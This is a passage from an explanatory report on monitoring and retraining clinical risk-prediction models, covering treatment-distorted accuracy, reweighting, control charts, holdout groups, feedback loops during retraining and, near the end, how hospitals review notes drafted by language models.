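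The table is too simple for most hospitals to use directly. Before a hospital deploys a model, staff usually treat some patients and not others, and the AUC can change through ordinary drift. But one realistic counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment does not establish that a model is safe. Poor accuracy does not establish that a model is unsafe either, since the paper suggests that poor results such as Wong's for the Epic sepsis model might partly reflect successful treatment. This could be true only if clinicians had been acting on the scores.

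### Potential outcomes

To judge a score that guides care, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to the same patients without that care. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the care and Y(0) without it, but the record contains only one. The readmission score's PPV without calls is P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged), but Y(0) is missing for every patient a nurse called.

Sometimes the problem starts before deployment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Krijthe, Peek and colleagues, 2025) points out that most prediction models come from observational data that include some patients who had already received treatment. A low predicted risk may then mean only that similar patients do well with the usual care.

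A hospital could calculate the PPV from the flagged patients whom nobody called, but nurses do not choose whom to call at random. Suppose half of the 260 flagged patients are frail, and nurses call 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

| Flagged patients | Would return without a call | Not called | Not called and returned | Each counts as | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 frail | 65 | 26 | 13 | 5 patients | 65 |
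| 130 others | 25 | 104 | 20 | 1.25 patients | 25 |
| All 260 | 90 | 130 | 33 | | 90 |

Among the uncalled patients, 33 of 130 returned, which gives a PPV of 25.4%. This is too low because most uncalled patients were not frail. The last two columns correct for this by weighting each patient by one divided by their probability of not being called. Frail patients had a 20% chance of not being called, so each uncalled frail patient counts as five. The weighting gives the correct PPV of 90 out of 260, or 34.6%.

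Reweighting depends on two assumptions. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. If nurses called all but one of the frail patients, that one patient would represent 130, and the estimated PPV would be either 10% or 60% depending on whether that patient returned. The more staff trust the score, the closer they come to this situation. Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have done without treatment. If a nurse calls a patient because they sounded breathless at discharge, and nobody recorded the breathlessness, the weights will be wrong and collecting more data won't reveal the error.

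### Three standards, two kinds of data

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), from UCSF and the FDA, applied these ideas to control charts in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. Their example is also a readmission model. A clinician sees the score and either books a follow-up appointment (a = 1) or discharges the patient without one (a = 0). The model predicts a separate risk, f(x, a), for each choice, and ŷ(x, a) is the corresponding yes-or-no prediction.

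The team compared three standards that the model might have to meet. The least strict sets a minimum for average predictive value:

P(Y(a) = v | ŷ(X, a) = v) ≥ c(a, v)

With v = 1 this is the PPV, and with v = 0 it is the negative predictive value. A stricter standard sets a minimum in each of several patient groups chosen beforehand:

P(Y(a) = v | ŷ(X, a) = v, X in group k) ≥ c(a, v, k)

The strictest requires that the predicted risk is not overconfident for any kind of patient, beyond a small tolerance δ:

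s × [f(x, a) − P(Y(a) = 1 | x)] ≤ δ

Here s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below. With δ at 2 percentage points, a prediction of 70% fails if the true risk is 60%, and a prediction of 10% fails if the true risk is 20%. A prediction of 30% passes if the true risk is 20%, because it errs towards 50%. Most readmission risks are below 50%, so this standard would mainly catch patients whose risk the model underestimates. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, but a hospital worried about wasted calls would need another chart to catch overestimates.

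A hospital can check each standard with observational data, where clinicians choose the treatment, or with data from patients whose treatment it has randomised. The charts for these two kinds of data need different assumptions.

| Standard | Randomised data | Observational data |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive value | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee | Positivity and conditional exchangeability, plus a preliminary study of whom clinicians treat |
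| Predictive value in each group | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee | The same, though the hospital can give less weight to groups that break positivity |
| No overconfidence | None | Conditional exchangeability |

All the charts are versions of the CUSUM. To monitor the PPV without follow-up, the chart adds up the following quantity over flagged patients and looks for the starting point that gives the largest total:

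c − 1(no follow-up and readmitted) / p

The numerator is 1 for a patient who had no follow-up and was readmitted, and 0 for anyone else. p is the patient's chance of getting no follow-up. If c is 0.346 and p is 0.2, one such readmission moves the chart by −4.65, while each of the other patients moves it by +0.35. These large jumps make changes harder to detect. The chart for overconfidence adds s × (f − Y) − δ for each patient, where f is the predicted risk for the treatment the patient received. It has no weights, so no single patient can move it by more than about 1.

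In simulations, the true risk rose suddenly by 10 or 20 percentage points after 500 patients. The rise affected everyone, a group the chart monitored, or a group it did not monitor, and applied either with or without follow-up, making 12 scenarios. A naive chart, which did not account for the effect of treatment, detected the rise fastest when it affected everyone, partly because the observed PPV had already dropped when the model came into use. In other scenarios, this chart was among the slowest.

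Of the charts that allowed for treatment, the one for overconfidence consistently detected changes best, and its advantage was largest when the change was small or affected few patients. Randomised data helped only when the risk changed among patients who had follow-up. When the risk changed among patients without follow-up, changes were detected faster with observational data, because clinicians had left more patients without follow-up.

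Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with observational data would be reasonable for this model. This is convenient for hospitals because it needs no randomisation or preliminary study. However, the simulated clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, so the simulations could not show what happens when the main assumption fails. An alarm might also mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

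### Monitoring only untreated patients

Many models predict only what will happen with standard care. For these models, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method that uses only the patients who received standard care, because the prediction did not alter their treatment. These patients tend to have low predicted risk, so their overall error rate is misleading. But a hospital can still check whether outcomes have changed over time among those with the same predicted risk.

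This works under either of two conditions. One is conditional exchangeability, as above. The other is that any bias from clinicians' unrecorded reasons stays constant. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain score would return without a call, but only 24% of those whom nurses leave uncalled, because nurses tend to call patients who look unwell. If both figures later rise by 10 points, data from the uncalled patients still show the size of the change, although they underestimate the level.

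The team's chart, the score-based CUSUM, adds up a measure of how strongly each patient's outcome points to a change:

Cₜ = max over k of ‖ Σ ∇ log p(Yᵢ | Zᵢ; θᵢ₋₁, δ) ‖, summed from patient k to patient t, with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to δ at δ = 0

Zᵢ contains the predicted risk and any other recorded data the hospital wants to use to compare patients. θᵢ₋₁ describes the usual link between predictions and outcomes, estimated only from earlier patients, and δ is the size of a possible change. In the simplest version, each term is the outcome minus the expected risk. A patient with an expected risk of 30% adds 0.70 if they return and subtracts 0.30 if they stay at home. The chart alarms if the total, counted from any earlier patient, is too far from zero in either direction, so the hospital does not have to decide in advance how large a deterioration it wants to detect.

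The alarm limit also changes over time. Software simulates many charts for the same sequence of patients as if nothing had changed, then sets the limit for each date so that only a chosen share of the simulated charts would have crossed it by then. The limit therefore accounts for changes in the mix of untreated patients as clinicians come to trust the model more or less. With TREWS, a sepsis warning system, clinicians' willingness to respond depended on their earlier experience with it.

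In the team's simulations, the risk changed most among patients with the highest scores. Greater trust in the model slowed detection because it left fewer of these patients untreated. The score-based chart could still detect the change when trust was high, but a chart that used reweighting never did, even with the exact treatment probabilities.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, tested what happens when clinicians start choosing patients differently at the same moment as the risk changes. In this worst case, the chart's chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely. But clinicians who notice that a model is failing have good reason to rely more on their own judgement, so the two changes could easily come close together.

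The team also tried the chart on records of 2,434 patients from UCSF. A model trained on operations between January 2018 and May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The next 200 patients provided the baseline, and simulated monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, as did a slower Bayesian method. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-sickness drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were.

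The alarm is plausible, but the researchers had set the limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm, and they assumed conditional exchangeability, which they could not check. The chart doesn't show which of the changes mattered. The model was also weak. A version that the team kept retraining raised no alarm, but its AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, so a model can stay well calibrated and still be of little use for choosing whom to treat.

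### Holdout groups

A hospital can choose some patients at random and withhold their scores from the people caring for them. The outcomes in this holdout group show what happens without the score's influence. Because the patients are chosen at random, the hospital doesn't need to guess why clinicians treated some patients and not others. For monitoring, the software should still calculate the hidden scores so that the hospital can compare them with the outcomes.

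Suppose the hospital withholds calls from a random 10% of flagged patients, or 26 a month.

| After | Patients held out | Expected readmissions, held out | Expected rate among called patients | Readmissions the calls would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78 | 27 (34.6%) | 23.1% | 9 |
| 12 months | 312 | 108 (34.6%) | 23.1% | 36 |

After three months, the difference between the groups would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. After a year, it would be clear, and the hospital would know the score's true PPV to within about 5 percentage points. The hospital would have learned that the score still works and that the calls are effective, but the comparison would have led to 36 avoidable readmissions.

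Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study how large such a group should be when the hospital will use it to build the next model. The total cost for N patients is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n patients. A larger holdout group exposes more people to k₁ but makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. If extra data bring diminishing returns, there is a best size between the two extremes.

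They also prove that, under their assumptions, the extra loss from imperfect scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with a holdout group, where N is the number of patients, but grows at least in proportion to N without one. With eight times as many patients, this loss would be about four times as high with a holdout group and at least eight times as high without one. The result is about very large populations, so it supports holdout groups more strongly in a national screening programme than in a single small hospital.

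Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Women in the holdout group would get no score at their first scan, and doctors would decide about aspirin as they did before the score existed. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is not enough to use women who received a score but no aspirin. This is compatible with monitoring only untreated patients, because the aims differ. Building a new model requires the correct level of risk, while monitoring only has to detect a change, which is possible even if the level is biased, as long as the bias is constant.

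A holdout group fails if doctors treat its patients using what they have learned from other patients' scores. As in the trials described earlier, the hospital can reduce this problem by randomising clinicians instead of patients, but it then needs more patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend randomising clinicians to show that a model is safe.

### Randomising the prediction itself

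In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl, in *Actions Have Consequences*, proposed a test for performativity that a hospital could run before training or installing a model. For each case, a coin toss decides whether staff receive a positive or a negative prediction. If outcomes then differ between the two groups, the predictions must have caused the difference. The required number in each group is

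N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after negative and positive predictions, and 3.84 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. If calls cut readmissions from 15% to 10% for patients in general, the formula gives about 340 patients per group. If they cut them only to 14%, it gives about 9,500. The authors call effects that are too small for the available sample "regions of indistinguishability".

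These numbers are too low for planning a study. The formula gives the sample size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. A hospital would need roughly twice as many patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The researchers tested the method on standard datasets with simulated effects added, and on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed items at random on its pages. In the men's section, where placement had a tiny effect on clicks, the test detected that effect in 52% of samples of 100,000. The researchers did not try the method on patients in care. The test can also miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others, because it compares only the overall rates.

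Showing doctors random scores is much harder to justify ethically than withholding scores from a holdout group, because a random score may mislead doctors who would otherwise rely on their ordinary clinical judgement. An ethics committee seems very unlikely to approve random predictions of death in intensive care. Hospitals could more safely randomise the action, such as an extra telephone call, among patients for whom acting or not acting would both be reasonable.

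### Withholding a score or not knowing

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes three options for a hospital whose model is ageing, each of which harms someone: leave the model alone, update it without a holdout group, or update it with one. The paper concludes that holdout groups are acceptable only in some settings, and warns that careless use could produce "gross violations of widely accepted research ethics principles".

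Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue more strongly for holdout groups. They say that a holdout group limits the harm from inaccurate care to its own members, whereas without one every patient gets a worse score. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without the score would be intolerable. They consider holdout groups more acceptable for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which ordinary care often detects.

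Their argument has a weakness, because a small gain for many patients does not by itself justify a serious loss for a few who never agreed to it. That objection depends on whether patients in the holdout group lose anything by going without the AI's output. For most products nobody knows, since only three of the 1,357 AI devices in the FDA review described earlier had been tested on patient-centred outcomes. In the mortality example, patients in a holdout group would have been safer than the others.

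The case for withholding alerts is therefore strongest before a good trial has shown that the system helps, and much weaker afterward. If a trial showed that a sepsis alert saved lives, a hospital could hardly justify withholding it for one patient in ten to keep treatment from distorting the accuracy figures. The hospital would do better to monitor untreated patients and track deaths directly, accepting that it would detect some changes late.

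Hiding a score is also a problem because the hospital has a warning about a specific patient and tells no one. It could leave patients above a certain risk out of the holdout group, but it would then learn nothing about the score's accuracy for them. Asking for consent would help, although patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

The choice can be easier when nurses don't have time to call every flagged patient. If they can make only 200 of the 260 calls each month, 60 flagged patients will go without one anyway. Assigning some of the 200 calls by lot would give the hospital a randomised comparison without reducing the number of calls. The nurses would lose some freedom to choose the patients who worry them most, so the hospital could let them choose who gets most of the calls and draw lots only for the rest.

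## How retraining on the system's own effects can degrade it

If nurses' calls prevent some of the readmissions a model predicts, the model can seem to overestimate risk. Retraining it on recent patients will then wrongly teach it that the patients the nurses called would have been at low risk even without the calls.

### One retraining of the readmission model

Suppose nurses call every patient with a predicted risk of at least 25% and, as before, a call prevents a third of readmissions. Without a call, 100 of the 260 flagged patients would have a 45% risk of readmission and the other 160 would have a 28.1% risk. Each year the developer refits the model on the previous year's discharges, without knowing which patients the nurses called.

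| Model in use | Predicted risk, top 100 | Predicted risk, next 160 | Patients called | Readmissions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 28.1% | 260 | 120 |
| After first retraining | 30% | 18.8% | 100 | 135 |
| After second retraining | 30% | 28.1% | 260 | 120 |
| After third retraining | 30% | 18.8% | 100 | 135 |

After the first retraining, 160 patients fall below the threshold and stop getting calls, and 15 more of them are readmitted. The data for the second retraining include those readmissions, so the calls resume, but they stop again after the third.

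An ordinary test before release would not catch this, because the retrained model, though worse, looks better than the original until it is in use. On the previous year's records, the retrained model predicts 60 readmissions among the 260 patients, exactly the number that occurred, while the original predicts 90.

Decisions can change the inputs as well as the outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a "feature feedback loop", in which a decision alters a value that the next model uses. If the readmission model counted recent contacts with the hospital, for example, the nurses' calls would raise that count.

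### When a wrong output becomes the label

Self-fulfilling predictions cause a second problem. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicted death, and the patient would otherwise have survived, the next model learns that such patients die. An image classifier can cause a similar error without affecting the patient's outcome. If a radiologist accepts a false finding from the classifier, the report lists a disease the patient does not have, and a developer who takes labels from reports will train on that error.

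*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation could change the survivor's label to a death. It then updated the model on the altered records and chose a new threshold meant to keep the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model flags) at 20%.

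On test data with correct labels, the false positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed about the same. As a simplified example, suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and the model flags 180 of them, or 20%. If all 180 are recorded as deaths, 720 recorded survivors remain. A new threshold that flags 20% of those adds another 144, so the model now flags 324 of the 900 true survivors, or 36%. Two more updates raise the rate to 49% and then 59%. The AUC does not change because the model still ranks patients in the same order. In the developer's records, the false positive rate is 20% after every update.

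This calculation assumes that the developer uses only the newest records. In the simulation, keeping the original training data slowed the rise. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had found that it was the best way to adapt to a new record system. A method that works well for ordinary drift can be a poor choice when the model influences the labels it is retrained on.

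Adam and colleagues also suggest treating a rise in recorded sensitivity after the model comes into use as a warning sign, though few hospitals would investigate what looks like an improvement. If the model in the calculation flagged 70 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway, its true sensitivity would be 70%. With the 180 false deaths added, it would appear to have caught 250 of 280 deaths, or 89%.

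### Predictions that settle or swing

Later in 2020, Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed the first problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They call it "naive updating" when a developer fits a new model to data that the old one has influenced, then simply replaces the old model with the new one. In one of their examples, a score for emergency admissions identifies a drug as dangerous. Doctors take patients off the drug, fewer of them need admission, and the next score underestimates the drug's danger.

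The analysis makes two assumptions that favor the developer: each new model predicts perfectly under the conditions in which it was trained, and a higher score always leads to more care. Even then, the predictions may swing between two values forever, or settle at a point where each one matches the outcome of the care it leads to.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give an example of the second result, with a patient whose risk is 50% without extra care and 10% with full care. Suppose the amount of care rises steadily with the score and is complete at a score of 60%:

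risk = 0.5 − (2/3) × score

The first model gives this patient a score of 50%. Staff respond with a lot of care, and the risk falls to 16.7%, which becomes the second model's score. Staff then do much less, so the risk rises to 38.9%. Later scores are 24.1%, 33.9% and 27.4%, and they approach 30%. At a score of 30%, staff give just enough care to bring the risk to 30%, so retraining no longer changes the score. If each extra point on the score lowered the risk by more than one point, the scores would not settle.

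Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of building models can produce worse observed performance once staff act on the predictions. Managers might then reject an update that improved the model.

### Error amplification

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) named the second problem in another simulation study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Error amplification occurs when a model's mistakes corrupt later labels and updates reinforce those mistakes. The definition excludes correct predictions that prevent an outcome, which the researchers treat as a separate problem that needs other methods.

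The choice of threshold strongly affects how much retraining degrades the model. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. On the intensive care data, that gave a false positive rate of 19%. The team instead chose the threshold with the fewest false positives among those with an acceptable F1 score. This reduced the rate to 9%, and the model performed better in most later years. When the initial false positive rate was high, larger neural networks deteriorated more than smaller ones because they can fit wrong labels more closely.

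The most useful comparison for hospitals concerns human review. One model had a 20% false positive rate, but a random half of its errors never reached the record. Another had a 10% rate, and all its errors reached the record. Both added about the same number of wrong labels at first, yet the first model deteriorated much less. Random correction removes some of the model's most confident errors, while a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones. Clinicians who check confident outputs as well as doubtful ones may therefore also limit deterioration in the next version.

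A silent trial cannot reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the outputs.

### The Mount Sinai simulations

In the largest study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) at Mount Sinai in New York used intensive care data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period and simulated its use in the next. They relabelled a chosen share of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals, as if treatment had worked. They then retrained the model and reset its threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%.

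After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity in relative terms, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, which summarises the version published in 2023. In the preprint, specificity fell from 44% to 27% when only 5% of correct predictions prevented a death, raising false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second scenario, a hospital used a model for acute kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When using the first model prevented the injury in half of the cases it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. In a third scenario, both models ran at once, and acting on one model's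 prediction could make the other's out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct predictions, this made more than a quarter of all predictions invalid.

Successful treatment probably doesn't explain all of the first result. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% with no interventions, 48% when 5% of correct predictions prevented a death, and 41% when 50% did. Specificity fell 12 points at the 5% rate, but only seven more when the rate was ten times higher.

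Another assumption may explain much of the initial drop. The simulation also changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, to represent neglect by staff who relied on it. Because these patients had low scores, the model would need a lower threshold to keep catching 90% of recorded deaths, and would then flag many more survivors. The drop might be smaller in a hospital where staff did not neglect low-scoring patients.

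### How much clinicians trust the model

All four studies depend on assumptions about what clinicians do with a prediction.

| Study | Assumed response | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, 2020 | Clinicians accept between 50% and 100% of wrong predictions of death | Survivors become deaths |
| Liley and colleagues | Staff always give more care when the score is higher | Prevented outcomes look like low risk |
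| Adam and colleagues, 2022 | Clinicians accept every wrong prediction in most experiments | Negative cases become positive |
| Vaid and colleagues | Between 5% and 75% of correctly predicted deaths are averted, and 1% of safe patients suffer neglect | Deaths become survivals, and a few survivals become deaths |

Full trust is unrealistic for most tools. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, clinical officers fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts. The 2020 study describes its analysis as worst-case, and in its simulations the model degraded more slowly when clinicians trusted it less. The team also simulated clinicians who grew more sceptical as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose shifting threshold made its errors look rarer than they were.

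Researchers do not appear to have documented either kind of retraining loop in a deployed medical model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. The patient dies, and after retraining the model predicts 0% for similar patients. The real example in the 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues comes from housing, where an analysis found that Zillow's price estimates amplified their own errors.

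The lack of real cases is only weak evidence that hospitals are safe from this problem. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, reports that many models in clinical use may have no updating strategy, so there have been few retrainings to study. Hospitals also rarely record which predictions staff acted on, and without that information they could not tell a retraining loop from ordinary drift.

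### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out general conditions under which repeated retraining comes to rest. Their starting point is D(θ) from the previous section, which they call the distribution map because it links each model θ to the patient data it produces. Each retraining chooses the parameters that best fit the data produced by the previous model:

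θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

As before, ℓ is the error on a patient with data and outcome z. The map is ε-sensitive if a small change in the model produces a limited change in the data:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if they were piles of soil. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

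ε < γ / β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the patient above |
|---|---|---|
| ε | The most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model | 2/3 |
| β | The most that the slope of the error can change per unit of change in the data or the model (smoothness) | 2 |
| γ | The least that the error curves upwards around its lowest point (strong convexity) | 2 |

The values in the last column are for a model whose only parameter is the patient's score, with error measured by its square. The scores converge because ε, at 2/3, is less than γ/β, which is 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable score by εβ/γ, or two-thirds. The score takes eight retrainings to get from 50% to within one point of 30%, so a hospital that retrained once a year would spend eight years with a score that was alternately too high and too low.

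If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from the paper, the outcome always occurs when the prediction is below 50% and never when it is 50% or more, so retraining switches the prediction between 100% and 0% forever. The 160 patients near the readmission threshold are in a similar position. A simple model used on patients with widely varying risks may still meet the condition, because a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the threshold. The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their error functions are not strongly convex.

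### Stable, accurate and good for patients

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The "performatively optimal" model has the lowest error when the developer judges each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. These can be different models, and neither is necessarily the best for patients. The developer can calculate all three for the patient above.

| Score | Description | Resulting risk | Average squared error |
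|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stable under retraining | 30% | 0.210 |
| 35.7% | Lowest error | 26.2% | 0.202 |
| 50% | Correct risk without extra care | 16.7% | 0.250 |
| 60% | Prompts full care | 10% | 0.340 |

The two scores that help the patient most have the largest errors. A hospital that wants staff to do more would do better to report the correct 50% risk and change the rule for who receives full care than to exaggerate the risk to 60%. Care also has drawbacks that neither stability nor accuracy measures, so full care may not be right for everyone.

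Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly to the model. In that case, a developer who wants low error can look for a stable model, which is much easier to find. A developer can check stability with one model and the data it produces, whereas proving a model optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Clinicians are also more likely to trust a score that doesn't change with every update, but stability does not show that patients are receiving the right care.

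### New results on retraining

Perdomo's theorem requires the model's influence to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong, if the developer adds a penalty for large predictions. In the simplest case:

new score = (s + b × old score) / (1 + δ)

Here s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, b is the strength of the feedback and δ is the size of the penalty. The scores settle if the absolute value of b is smaller than 1 + δ. For the patient above, s is 50% and b is −2/3, so the scores settle without a penalty.

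If staff responded more strongly, with b at −1.5, the scores would not settle without a penalty. With δ = 1 they would settle at 14.3%, but the patient's actual risk at that score would be 28.6%. The penalty makes retraining stable by halving the predicted risk, which would be dangerous if staff took the score as the patient's actual risk. Hardt gives a formula for converting such a score back if the developer knows b.

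Two retrainings are enough to find b. The patient's first three scores were 50%, 16.7% and 38.9%. The score changed by −33.3 points and then by +22.2. Dividing the second change by the first gives −2/3, so b is 2/3. The risk without extra care is then 16.7 + (2/3) × 50, or 50%. In principle, a developer could recover this risk from three successive models without a holdout group. But the method assumes that neither the patients nor the staff's response changed between retrainings, and hospitals usually retrain because something has changed. The patient would also have received too little care under the second model.

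Verification bias can also mislead retraining. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on patients with a known outcome can produce a model as far as possible from the correct one, even if predictions have no effect on outcomes. If a classifier decides who gets a follow-up test, the cases it misses never enter its retraining data, so retraining doesn't teach it to find them.

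Their remedy is to keep the untested patients in the training data and assume the worst about them within a plausible range. The possible error in each retraining depends on the share of untested patients multiplied by the width of that range. In the earlier scan example, 8,550 of 10,000 patients had no follow-up test. With no information about their disease risk, the range has a width of 1 and the product is 0.855. If the hospital could show that the risk was below 1% for every kind of untested patient, the product would be 0.00855. The random testing described earlier would narrow the range. Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation, not on patients, and it did nearly as well as retraining with every label.

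### Data that break the loop

Any solution starts with recording, for each patient, the model version, the score, the threshold, whether a clinician saw the output, and what staff did in response. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals begin tracking this immediately, because nobody can reconstruct it later.

The record alone does not correct the next model. In the Mount Sinai simulations, neither removing patients whose predictions staff had acted on nor adding a field that marked them fully restored performance. The readmission example shows one reason. Removing all 260 called patients would leave the new model with no examples of patients with a risk above 25%.

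The developer can make better use of the record by modelling the treatment explicitly. They train the model to predict each patient's risk with and without a call, and the hospital uses the risk without a call to decide whom to call. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". It works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it needs the two assumptions described in the previous section, and positivity fails if nurses call every patient with a high score.

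Patients near the threshold can supply some of the missing information. A patient with a predicted risk of 24% is much like one with 26%, but only the second gets a call, so comparing many such pairs shows the effect of the calls. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change during use. Updates can help by moving some patients across the threshold, which creates new comparisons. But updating too early or too often makes the model fit random noise, and the method fails if clinicians can adjust the inputs to get the result they want.

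Holdout groups provide the missing outcomes directly. The earlier example held out 10% of flagged patients, so each held-out patient can count as ten in the training data. A year's readmissions from that group would be enough to correct the model's overall level of predicted risk, but not to train a complex model. The hospital also needs to reserve some of these patients for testing, because tests on ordinary records would favour the wrong version of the model.

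Error amplification needs a different safeguard, tracing each label to its source. A laboratory result is usually independent of the model, but a diagnosis by a radiologist who has seen the model's output is not. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with a classifier's results. The review warns that the extracted labels may be wrong. They may also repeat the classifier's errors if the radiologists saw its output before writing their reports. A hospital could ask other radiologists to read a random sample of images without the output and use their diagnoses to estimate how reliable the other labels are.

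When nobody knows where the labels came from, it may help to exclude every patient whom the model flagged. In the 2020 simulations, this worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels, because the developer still had the original training data, which contained correctly labelled deaths. Excluding the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident worked worse than excluding patients at random.

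| Design | Helps when care prevents the outcome? | Helps when staff accept an error? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record outputs and actions | Only together with another design | Only together with another design | Extra work for staff and software changes |
| Model the treatment | Yes, if the record contains the reasons for treatment | Only if the error changed the treatment | Needs untreated patients with high scores |
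| Train on a holdout group | Yes | Yes, if those assigning the label have not seen the output | Some patients go without the system's help |
| Trace labels to their source | No | Yes | Fewer usable labels, and the cost of independent readings |

A hospital that can do none of this can still keep the score fixed and update the rule for acting on it, as Liley and colleagues suggest. If calls work well for patients with a risk of 28%, the nurses should keep calling them, which doesn't require a new model. This approach works only while the old score still describes the patients reasonably well, so the hospital has to keep checking for drift.

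## Monitoring language models that write free text

The charts and corrections in the previous sections compare a number or a yes-or-no flag with a recorded outcome. A draft note or a reply to a patient has no such outcome, so someone has to read the text and judge it.

### How free text differs from a risk score

The readmission score uses the same fields for every patient and predicts one outcome. A hospital's language model may summarise records, answer questions and draft letters, and staff can type whatever they like. Stanford opened ChatEHR, a chatbot that reads patients' records, to its clinicians in September 2025. Shah and colleagues sorted the requests into 849 groups of medical tasks. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched a task in MedHELM, the collection of medical tests Stanford had used to help choose its models.

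Free text often has no single right answer, and experts disagree about its quality. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. Clinicians also phrase requests differently and expect more of a model as they get used to it, so the error rate can change even if the model and the patients stay the same.

The vendor may also change the model without notice. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to record which version they validated. It also advises them to distinguish vendors' updates from local changes, such as a new analyser or report format, because the two may need different checks.

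### A monitoring procedure

Suppose a language model drafts 10,000 notes a month, and 500 of them (5%) contain a clinically significant error. The hospital does not know this error rate, but it can follow five steps to estimate it and watch for changes.

1. Draw a random sample of notes each month, with extra notes from high-risk categories.
2. Have clinicians grade the sample against a written rubric.
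3. Have a second language model, known as an LLM judge, grade all the notes against the same rubric, and use the clinicians' grades to correct its count.
4. Re-run a fixed set of test cases every week and after every announced update.
5. Send each suspected severe error to a named clinician the same day, whatever the overall rate.

For the first step, suppose 1,000 of the notes record a change of medicine, and errors in these notes are more dangerous. Clinicians review 200 of these notes and 200 of the others.

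| Notes | Total | Reviewed | Errors found | Each reviewed note counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of medicine | 1,000 | 200 | 28 | 5 notes | 140 |
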